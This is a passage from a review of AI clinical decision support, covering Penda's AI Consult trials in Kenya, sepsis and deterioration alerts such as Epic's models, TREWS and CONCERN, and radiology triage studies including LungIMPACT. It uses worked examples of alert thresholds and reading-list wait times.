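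*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this version between July and September 2024. Clinicians used it in 47% of 78,366 consultations. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these and found that the AI's guidance fitted local guidelines in 99%. In one helpful case, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The AI pointed out that her blood results suggested anaemia, and the clinician added it to the record.

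The panel also found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug or a missing diagnosis. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of these consultations and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

The final record contained 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but the AI helped to reduce an existing risk in only 118 of the 547 records that had one (22%). Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Their own audit weakens this inference, because most of the 37 cases that the panel rated as major concerns involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such an error stays in the record if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice usually has no effect unless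 the clinician changes something.

In 362 consultations, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given useful guidance. In a parallel study, clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not suit their setting. For example, it sometimes suggested tests that the clinics could not do, or treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

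As with errors in scribes' notes, estimates of harm seem to depend on the reviewers' standards. Penda's own quality team had earlier reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. At the panel's rate of 7.8%, it would have found about eight cases with unsafe advice.

### AI Consult as a background check

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a check that runs automatically. The software sends the record to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). A green tick means the AI has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her decision.

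Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and were uncomfortable retracting it. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It chose GPT-4o partly for speed, because advice from a slower model might arrive after the clinician had moved on.

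Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

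The reviewers saw only what clinicians had written, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

A check that interrupts clinicians only for serious problems can still interrupt them often. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI group triggered a red result on the first check. By the end, 35% did. Korom and colleagues take this drop as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors, but the clinicians may also have learned which details to record to avoid an alert.

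### Whether patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics that tested whether better decisions helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the background check, because clinicians who switched between the two could apply what they had learned from the AI to consultations without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again used GPT-4o.

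The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each possible case.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

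Physicians reviewed 2,000 records. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the AI did not clearly improve antibiotic prescribing, the detection of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition.

Better decisions may not have led to better outcomes partly because about 98% of patients in the control group did well, so there were few treatment failures to prevent. Most of the patients had infections or fever. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than in other clinics. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

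Clinicians' responses to the alerts may be another reason. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts for the study and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alerts, but they followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice the reviewers had rated as safe and appropriate, since only 82 of the 1,000 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice.

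The trial found no safety problems linked to the AI. Independent reviewers attributed none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions across both groups to the tool. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

### An AI that interviews the patient

In the arrangements above, a clinician gathers the facts before the AI comments on them. AMIE, a research system from Google, instead questions the patient itself. *Beyond autonomy* reports that the original 2024 version surpassed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations. However, the conversations were entirely by text, with unlimited time and no real patients.

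A later version, G-AMIE, added a physician's supervision. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to question the patient and propose a diagnosis and management plan, and a physician decides whether to approve them. In their study of the first AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues describe a test with simulated patients in which G-AMIE identified the most appropriate diagnosis and plan in most cases. In the same test, primary care physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners and physician associates, who have less training, but performed no better and sometimes worse.

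A physician's approval is a weaker check here than in an ordinary consultation. Suppose a patient with chest discomfort types that it is "probably indigestion", and the AI never asks whether it comes on with exercise. The AI's summary could be accurate and its proposal consistent with every recorded answer. The physician would have to notice the missing question without having seen the patient wince or hesitate. A clinic that uses this arrangement should therefore give the physician the full conversation, an easy way to contact the patient and enough time to use both. The G-AMIE test used simulated patients, so it cannot show whether supervised interviews lead to better recoveries.

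### When the AI alone scores as well as the pair

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly higher than either group of physicians who used it. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in treatment planning. In the study, 250 physicians wrote plans for difficult cases. They scored about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale with MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a system built on the medical model MedGPT, than they did unaided. The system's own plans scored another 19 points higher than those the physicians wrote with its help.

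These results suggest that a clinician's review does not always improve an answer. If clinicians reject good advice as often as they did at Penda, requiring their approval harms some patients, which is a serious argument for letting the AI decide more.

But test cases leave out much of the work of diagnosis. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and written the results in a form that resembles the text language models are trained on. Everett and colleagues did not assess these steps in their trial. Their figure for AI alone also rests on 30 answers to only six cases. The lung cancer study scored written plans by how many of each case's requirements they met, so a physician could lose points for not writing down something she knew and would have done.

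A model can also reach the right diagnosis after making dangerous decisions on the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital admissions in stages for GPT-5.6 Sol and several other AI systems, with only the information available at each point. Among cases from a Chinese cardiology department that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. The most common failures were omitting urgent actions and settling on a conclusion too early. A high score for the final diagnosis is therefore not enough to establish that software can manage a patient on its own. The study did not test clinicians, so it cannot show that they would have been safer.

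Chen and colleagues also tested ways of correcting the AI after its first serious error. Detailed corrections, which told it what was wrong, what to do instead and why, fixed 73.6% of the errors, compared with 24.8% for only rejecting its decision. However, the AI soon made a new potentially unsafe decision after 30.2% of the detailed corrections. A physician supervising such a system therefore has to check its revised plan as well as its first one.

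Average scores also do not measure whether clinicians recognise the AI's wrong answers. At Penda, clinicians disregarded 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations from the first AI Consult, and nobody could have done so if the AI had acted on its own advice. The case for keeping a clinician in charge depends on how often clinicians stop such errors compared with how often they reject good advice.

The trials with clinicians used models that are now well behind the best available, and researchers have mostly tested newer models without clinicians. Bokov and colleagues compared second opinions that eight AI models wrote on difficult published cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on every criterion. Another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, graded the opinions, and no clinician used them to treat a patient. A newer model may well give better advice than GPT-4o did in Kenya,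 but most of the advice there was already sound, and clinicians often did not follow it. A hospital that buys a tool with a newer model should therefore measure how often its clinicians change a decision in response to the tool's advice, and whether the change was right.

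## Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Software that monitors for sepsis or another dangerous decline scores every patient's record day and night. Most alerts are false, even with the better models. Two large randomised trials, one of a passive deterioration score and one of a simple sepsis rule, found fewer deaths, but smaller trials show no clear effect.

### From the record to the bedside

Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record software, released one sepsis model in 2018 and another in 2022. Both calculate a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

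A high score means a patient's record resembles those of earlier patients who developed sepsis. Suppose a woman has a fast pulse and a slight fever the day after a hip replacement, and her score passes the alert threshold. She may have sepsis, but pain, blood loss or a clot in the lung could produce similar readings. Unless a hospital protocol starts treatment automatically, a clinician has to decide how soon to see her, which tests to order, and whether to start antibiotics or move her to intensive care.

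An interruptive alert opens a window or sends a message that the recipient has to deal with, while a passive score stays on the screen until someone looks at it. CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, places a green, yellow or red icon beside each name on the patient list (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). In a nurse-led review, a nurse checks the flagged patients first and calls a doctor about any she is worried about. This filters out some false alerts, but it adds a delay and requires a nurse to be available even at night.

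### How the threshold changes the workload

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have sepsis, and its software has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The software flags 35 of the 50 patients with sepsis and misses 15. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis, so 35 of 130 alerts, or 27%, are correct. The table compares this alert threshold with two others, also using invented figures.

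| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 96% | 25 | 38 | 25 | 40% |
| Middle | 70% | 90% | 35 | 95 | 15 | 27% |
| Low | 80% | 80% | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 10 more patients but adds 57 false alerts, or about 6 for each additional patient. Lowering it from middle to low finds 5 more but adds 95 false alerts, or 19 for each. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert, nurses would spend more than three hours checking false alerts for each of those last five patients.

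The calculation assumes that staff respond to every alert. In practice, they may stop responding when most alerts are false (alert fatigue). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, and attributes this to workload and fatigue as well as the model. Fatigue can make a less sensitive setting the better choice. Staff would reach 20 patients with sepsis if they acted on half the alerts at the low threshold, but 22 or 23 if they acted on 90% at the high threshold.

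The table also counts each patient once, although software that runs every 15 minutes scores each patient 96 times a day. Wong and colleagues counted both patients and scores for Epic's second model, at thresholds that caught 60% of the patients with sepsis. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. When the researchers counted individual high scores, staff would have had to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 of them to find one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. A vendor could quote either result, so a buyer needs to know whether a figure counts patients or scores.

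### Epic's two models

*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the best-known test of Epic's first sepsis model, published by Wong and colleagues in 2021. Hospitals across the United States were already using the model. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

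The second version of the model outperformed the first at all four US health systems in a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 hospital encounters. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, so a hospital should check which one it has.

No single threshold suited all four health systems, even though the model performed well on average. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. The model performed less well at the two specialist referral centres, possibly because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

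The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless there is one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the software can't reliably warn about them, a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means that it flags about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

### TREWS and the tools the FDA has authorised

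Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with nurses and intensive care doctors. One deployed version sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, and clinicians then recorded their evaluation in the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The evaluation rate is far higher than the 13% acknowledgement rate for Epic's model, though the hospitals and counting methods differed.

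In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on TREWS at five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than among patients whose clinicians did not. A slow response may mean that the ward was short of staff or that the patient had a confusing mixture of illnesses, and either could raise the risk of death regardless of the software.

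The FDA regulates sepsis alarms as devices because they leave clinicians little time for review. On 30 April 2026 it cleared a sepsis flag from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. The FDA documents reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) compare the flag with Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI product the agency had already authorised, although CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* calls the flag the first of its kind.

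ImmunoScore makes a single prediction after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture, while Bayesian Health's software monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Both may only assist a clinician and may not be the sole basis for a decision.

Medical Device Network credits the new clearance to the 2022 study, but the performance figures in the FDA documents come from a retrospective test on 7,732 hospital encounters. The software flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and did not flag 89.5% of those without it. Of its 1,895 individual flags, 11.7% were correct. Bayesian Health had set a target in advance that the lower end of the plausible range for sensitivity would exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the product despite the missed target, based on its overall performance, including the accuracy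 of individual flags in a population where only about 3% had sepsis. The test did not measure whether patients did better.

### Two measurement traps

A correct alert can be useless if the doctor already suspects sepsis. If she orders antibiotics and a blood culture at 2 p.m. and the software flags the patient at 3 p.m., the alert still counts as a success in a simple tally. Models can even learn from the doctor's suspicion. Epic's first model, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's apparent success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when the analysis used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before a blood culture. These percentages are not comparable with the 33% sensitivity in the 2021 study, which used a different measure.

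When testing a model, a hospital can avoid this problem by excluding every alert that comes after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to assess sepsis). Wong and colleagues did this for the second Epic model, and its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The test of Bayesian Health's software counted an alert as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the 79.4% figure doesn't show how often the software warns clinicians in time.

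The other trap is that treatment changes the outcome the model predicts. Suppose 10 of the 35 true alerts in the example lead to antibiotics early enough to prevent organ dysfunction, so those patients never meet the definition of sepsis. The records would then show 25 true alerts and 105 false ones. The share of correct alerts would appear to be 19% instead of 27%, even though the software had worked as intended.

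Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as possibly infected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both in a doubtful case can help get that case recorded as sepsis. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably when the four health systems introduced the second model, which is some reassurance. But the first model had already been sending alerts there, so it could have influenced the earlier rate too.

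### Did fewer patients die?

Accuracy studies cannot answer this question, but many researchers measure only accuracy. Only three of 11 studies of emergency sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened to care or patients.

Studies that group patients by how clinicians responded have the same weakness as the TREWS comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* is an extreme example. It put patients in the AI group if someone reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an alert, and everyone else in the usual care group. The cardiac arrest rate was 1.06% in the AI group and 2.07% in the usual care group. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would count as a usual care arrest. The AI group would therefore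 have had fewer arrests even if reassessment had no benefit.

Before-and-after studies avoid that problem but cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes over the same period. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes one such study, in which deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced alerts for nurses. New staff, a training campaign or a milder winter could have contributed to the fall.

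Randomised trials can separate these causes, but they have to be large to detect a difference in deaths. If 10% of patients with sepsis die and an alert would reduce that to 8%, a trial would need about 6,400 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised wards instead of patients. The two sepsis trials in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* had about 600 patients each, enough to measure the speed of treatment. One combined a flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, in Thailand, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%.

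Rossetti and colleagues ran a much larger trial of CONCERN. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units to display the coloured icon or continue with usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They counted 181 deaths in the CONCERN group (about 5.5 per 1,000 stays) and 265 in the smaller usual care group (about 9.5 per 1,000). After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with CONCERN.

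The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out people who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The CONCERN group had about 2 more of these transfers per 1,000 stays, which could explain part of the gap in deaths of 4 per 1,000, but not all of it. The trial also began during the COVID-19 pandemic, and patients moved between the two kinds of unit. A later correction lowered the estimated reduction in length of stay to about 4%. The trial is strong evidence for CONCERN in two US health systems, and a second trial elsewhere with similar results would make that evidence much stronger.

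The other large trial, SCREEN, tested a non-AI alert based on three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Five Saudi hospitals switched it on in 45 wards, a few at a time, in random order. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (Solomon, 2024) reports fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days with the alert, based on an analysis of 60,055 patients. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* objects that the published report never discusses whether the difference was large enough to matter clinically. Even so, the result is awkward for vendors of predictive models, because a hospital could use the same rule without buying one.

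Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled the randomised trials. In their main analysis, the odds of death with predictive models were 1.22 times those with standard care, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31. This range is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, and the investigators had very low confidence in the estimate. The main analysis did not include CONCERN, which also covered intensive care units, or SCREEN, which followed patients for longer than 30 days, so the pooled result is a poor reason to dismiss either trial. It does show that the remaining trials can establish little. In one of them, clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the AI display, which undid much of the randomisation.

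Some studies measure transfers to intensive care instead of deaths. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, found that the risk of a combined outcome of emergency response team calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower. Fewer transfers could mean that staff prevented deterioration, or that they left sick patients on the ward. In the CONCERN trial, transfers rose while deaths fell.

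### Setting up an alert

Each hospital should set the alert threshold using its own records and the number of alerts its staff can answer. If a ward can check 12 alerts a day, it gains nothing from a setting that produces 30. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat workload as a constraint on the cutoff. Several of them work for the software company AITRICS and so have a commercial interest in this approach.

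An alert should go to someone who can reach the patient and has the authority to start the next step, so it should not go to a doctor who is in an operating theatre. If a nurse receives the alert, the hospital needs to name the doctor to call and a substitute for when that doctor is busy.

An alert should require staff to assess the patient within a set time and briefly record their conclusion, including "not sepsis" and the reason. It should not require treatment, because if every alert in the original example led straight to antibiotics, 95 of the 130 patients would receive them for sepsis they did not have. Forcing staff to acknowledge each alert also does not guarantee a better result, since the CONCERN icon required no response.

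The software should wait a set time before repeating an alert. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. With this rule, if a nurse dismisses an alert at 10 a.m. and the patient's blood pressure drops at 1 p.m., the software would send nothing until 6 p.m. The hospital should therefore allow a new alert during the eight hours if the patient gets markedly worse.

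Staff also need a firm rule that the absence of an alert does not rule out disease. In the example, 15 of the 870 patients without an alert have sepsis, about one in 58. Other tools may miss far more. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events, partly because staff enter observations late or inconsistently. To avoid missing these patients, nurses should keep making their usual observations, and their own concern should be enough reason to call a doctor, whatever the score.

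## Moving urgent scans up the reading list

Triage software (CADt) changes how soon a radiologist reads a scan, but not who makes the diagnosis. It can save hours when the reading list is long but almost no time when it is short. Stroke alerts brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes in a randomised trial. In a much larger trial of chest X-rays, faster reports did not lead to faster lung cancer diagnoses.

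### From the scanner to the radiologist

When a scan is complete, the hospital's imaging system sends a copy to the AI, which scores it for a particular finding, such as a bleed in the brain or a clot in a lung artery. If the score passes a set threshold, the software moves the scan up the reading list, messages a team's phones, or both. A radiologist then examines the whole image and writes the report. Scans that the AI doesn't flag stay on the list and get the same reading later, unlike in autonomous triage.

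Without the software, radiologists generally read scans in order of arrival, interrupting their work for emergencies. With CADt, according to *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), emergencies still go first, followed by flagged scans and then unflagged ones. A flag therefore makes little difference to a patient whose doctor has already marked the scan as an emergency. It helps most when the request looks routine, as with a woman who has had headaches for a month and turns out to have a bleed.

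### Who waits less and who waits longer

Suppose 40 head scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes 10 minutes to read each. Four show a bleed. The AI flags three of those four and six of the 36 scans without a bleed. The radiologist reads the nine flagged scans first.

| Scans | Number | Average wait without AI | Average wait with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with a bleed | 3 | 195 minutes | 40 minutes | 155 minutes shorter |
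| Flagged, without a bleed | 6 | 195 minutes | 40 minutes | 155 minutes shorter |
| Not flagged, with a bleed | 1 | 195 minutes | 240 minutes | 45 minutes longer |
| Not flagged, without a bleed | 30 | 195 minutes | 240 minutes | 45 minutes longer |

Without AI, the first scan waits 0 minutes and the last waits 390, so the average is 195. With AI, the flagged scans wait between 0 and 80 minutes and the others between 90 and 390. The averages assume that the scans are in random order within each group and that no new ones arrive. The patient with the missed bleed could wait anywhere from 90 minutes to six and a half hours.

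The software cuts the average wait for the four patients with a bleed from 195 minutes to 90. A vendor could truthfully advertise this as a 54% reduction, even though one of the four now waits longer. The total wait for all 40 patients stays at 7,800 minutes, because reordering the list only shifts waiting from some patients to others.

For a list of *n* scans, of which the AI flags *f*, with *t* minutes of reading for each:

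Time saved by a flagged scan = t × (n − f) ÷ 2

Time lost by an unflagged scan = t × f ÷ 2

Flagging a scan saves time only when it moves that scan ahead of unflagged ones, so it saves less when the list is short. If each scan takes 10 minutes to read and the AI flags one of four waiting scans, that scan is read 15 minutes sooner on average. With two scans waiting, the average saving is 5 minutes, and the AI may take that long to analyse the image. Flagging saves no time if a radiologist is free to open each scan as it arrives, or if the AI flags every scan.

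FDA researchers have built a more realistic model in which scans keep arriving. According to Medical Letter on the CDC & FDA (2024), they found that triage software is more effective in busy, short-staffed settings. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) tested the model on scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The time saved in practice varied with the radiologists' workflow and matched the model's predictions. A hospital can therefore estimate how much time the software would save before buying it, if it knows how often scans arrive, how long they take to read, how many radiologists are working, how common the condition is, and how often the AI is right.

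### Stroke alerts

The best evidence of a benefit comes from stroke care, where the software mainly alerts a team. In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries (a large vessel occlusion). Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the procedure works less well the later it starts.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced Viz.ai software at four stroke centres in the Houston area, one at a time (*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*). The order was random, except that the main academic centre went last. The software took less than five minutes on average to receive and analyse a scan, then sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. The same app let the team view the images and message each other.

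Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the adjusted time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (plausible range 4 to 18). The median before the software was 100 minutes. The investigators could not separate the effect of the AI from that of the shared messaging. They also suggest that teams may have worked faster because colleagues could see how they responded to each alert.

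The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the software in use could live independently, compared with 32% of the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than would be expected from saving 11 minutes. The investigators had no clear explanation, but noted that fewer patients in the software group had clots in the internal carotid artery. The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it would have left out anyone who missed the procedure because the software had missed the clot.

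Before-and-after studies report similar or larger savings. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes a 262-patient study in which thrombectomy started 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals were 37 minutes faster. Hospitals work continually to shorten these times, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Some studies also involve vendors. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, had a co-author from Viz.ai.

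### Bleeds in the brain

Results for brain bleeds are mixed. Savage and colleagues evaluated Aidoc's triage product on 9,954 head scans from 7,371 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the AI and 149.9 minutes with it, according to Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* The radiologists were also no more accurate with the AI.

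How the software flags scans may explain some of the differences between studies. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, tried more than one method in a busy academic department. Pop-up messages had no effect on waiting times, but automatically reordering the list cut the wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes, according to Health Imaging. The saving was small, as one would expect when the wait was already short.

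At the other extreme, the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The time could fall that much only because scans had been waiting for hours. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged scans from emergency patients. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because moving flagged scans up the list delays the unflagged ones. In the example of 40 scans, flagged scans are read 200 minutes before unflagged ones, but only 155 minutes sooner than they would be without AI.

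Faster reading helps a patient only if someone acts on the result. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a retrospective study by Bark and colleagues, which estimated that AI could have found bleeds a median of 13 minutes sooner at one hospital. It would have saved half an hour or more for only 17 of 139 patients. Those 17 all had routine scans, none needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care, and nobody called the neurosurgeon on duty for any of them. Staff had apparently already put the sickest patients at the front of the list.

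In another study, by Davis and colleagues, reporting time fell from 67 to 59 minutes and length of hospital stay fell from 471 to 425 minutes, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*. Getting a report 8 minutes sooner is unlikely to shorten a stay by 46 minutes, so something else probably changed as well.

### LungIMPACT: faster reports, no faster diagnosis

The largest trial of scan triage, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff at five NHS trusts in England. It randomised weekdays instead of patients. On some days, the AI software, qXR, sent a notification to the reading list for every X-ray it flagged as suspected abnormal, so that staff could report it at once. On the other days it sent none. Staff could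 see the AI's marks on the images on all days, so the trial tested the effect of prioritisation, not of AI as a whole.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only those within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
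| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ either. With 558 cancers, the trial could have detected a 10-day improvement in the time to diagnosis, but its result is still compatible with diagnosis about a week earlier or later. The 53-day figure for CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans done for unrelated reasons.

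The report came 13 hours sooner, but patients then waited weeks for the steps that followed. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, yet only 477 patients in the trial had one that soon. In an earlier, much smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. To get this benefit, a hospital has to reserve CT appointments as well as reorder its reading list.

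AuntMinnie had reported better interim results in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. Buyers should therefore be cautious about early results that vendors present at conferences.

The trial also measured how much extra checking the flags could cause. The AI's findings differed from the radiology report on at least one point in 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. Woznitza and colleagues warn that false flags could cause alert fatigue here too. But 53 of the patients with cancer had an X-ray that was reported as normal and that the AI marked as abnormal. They waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both.

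A Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), reports a much larger time saving for chest X-rays, but reordering cannot explain most of it. Eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival, then read the same ones at least four weeks later with an AI-sorted list and AI-drafted reports. The mean time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. It fell by about 90% even for normal X-rays, which were at the back of the sorted list. Reordering alone cannot shorten the wait for every X-ray, so most of the saving must have come from faster reporting or other differences between the sessions. Reordering probably did help the critical X-rays, whose reports were finished an average of 42 minutes into the AI session, compared with 88 for normal ones.

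### Many conditions from one scan

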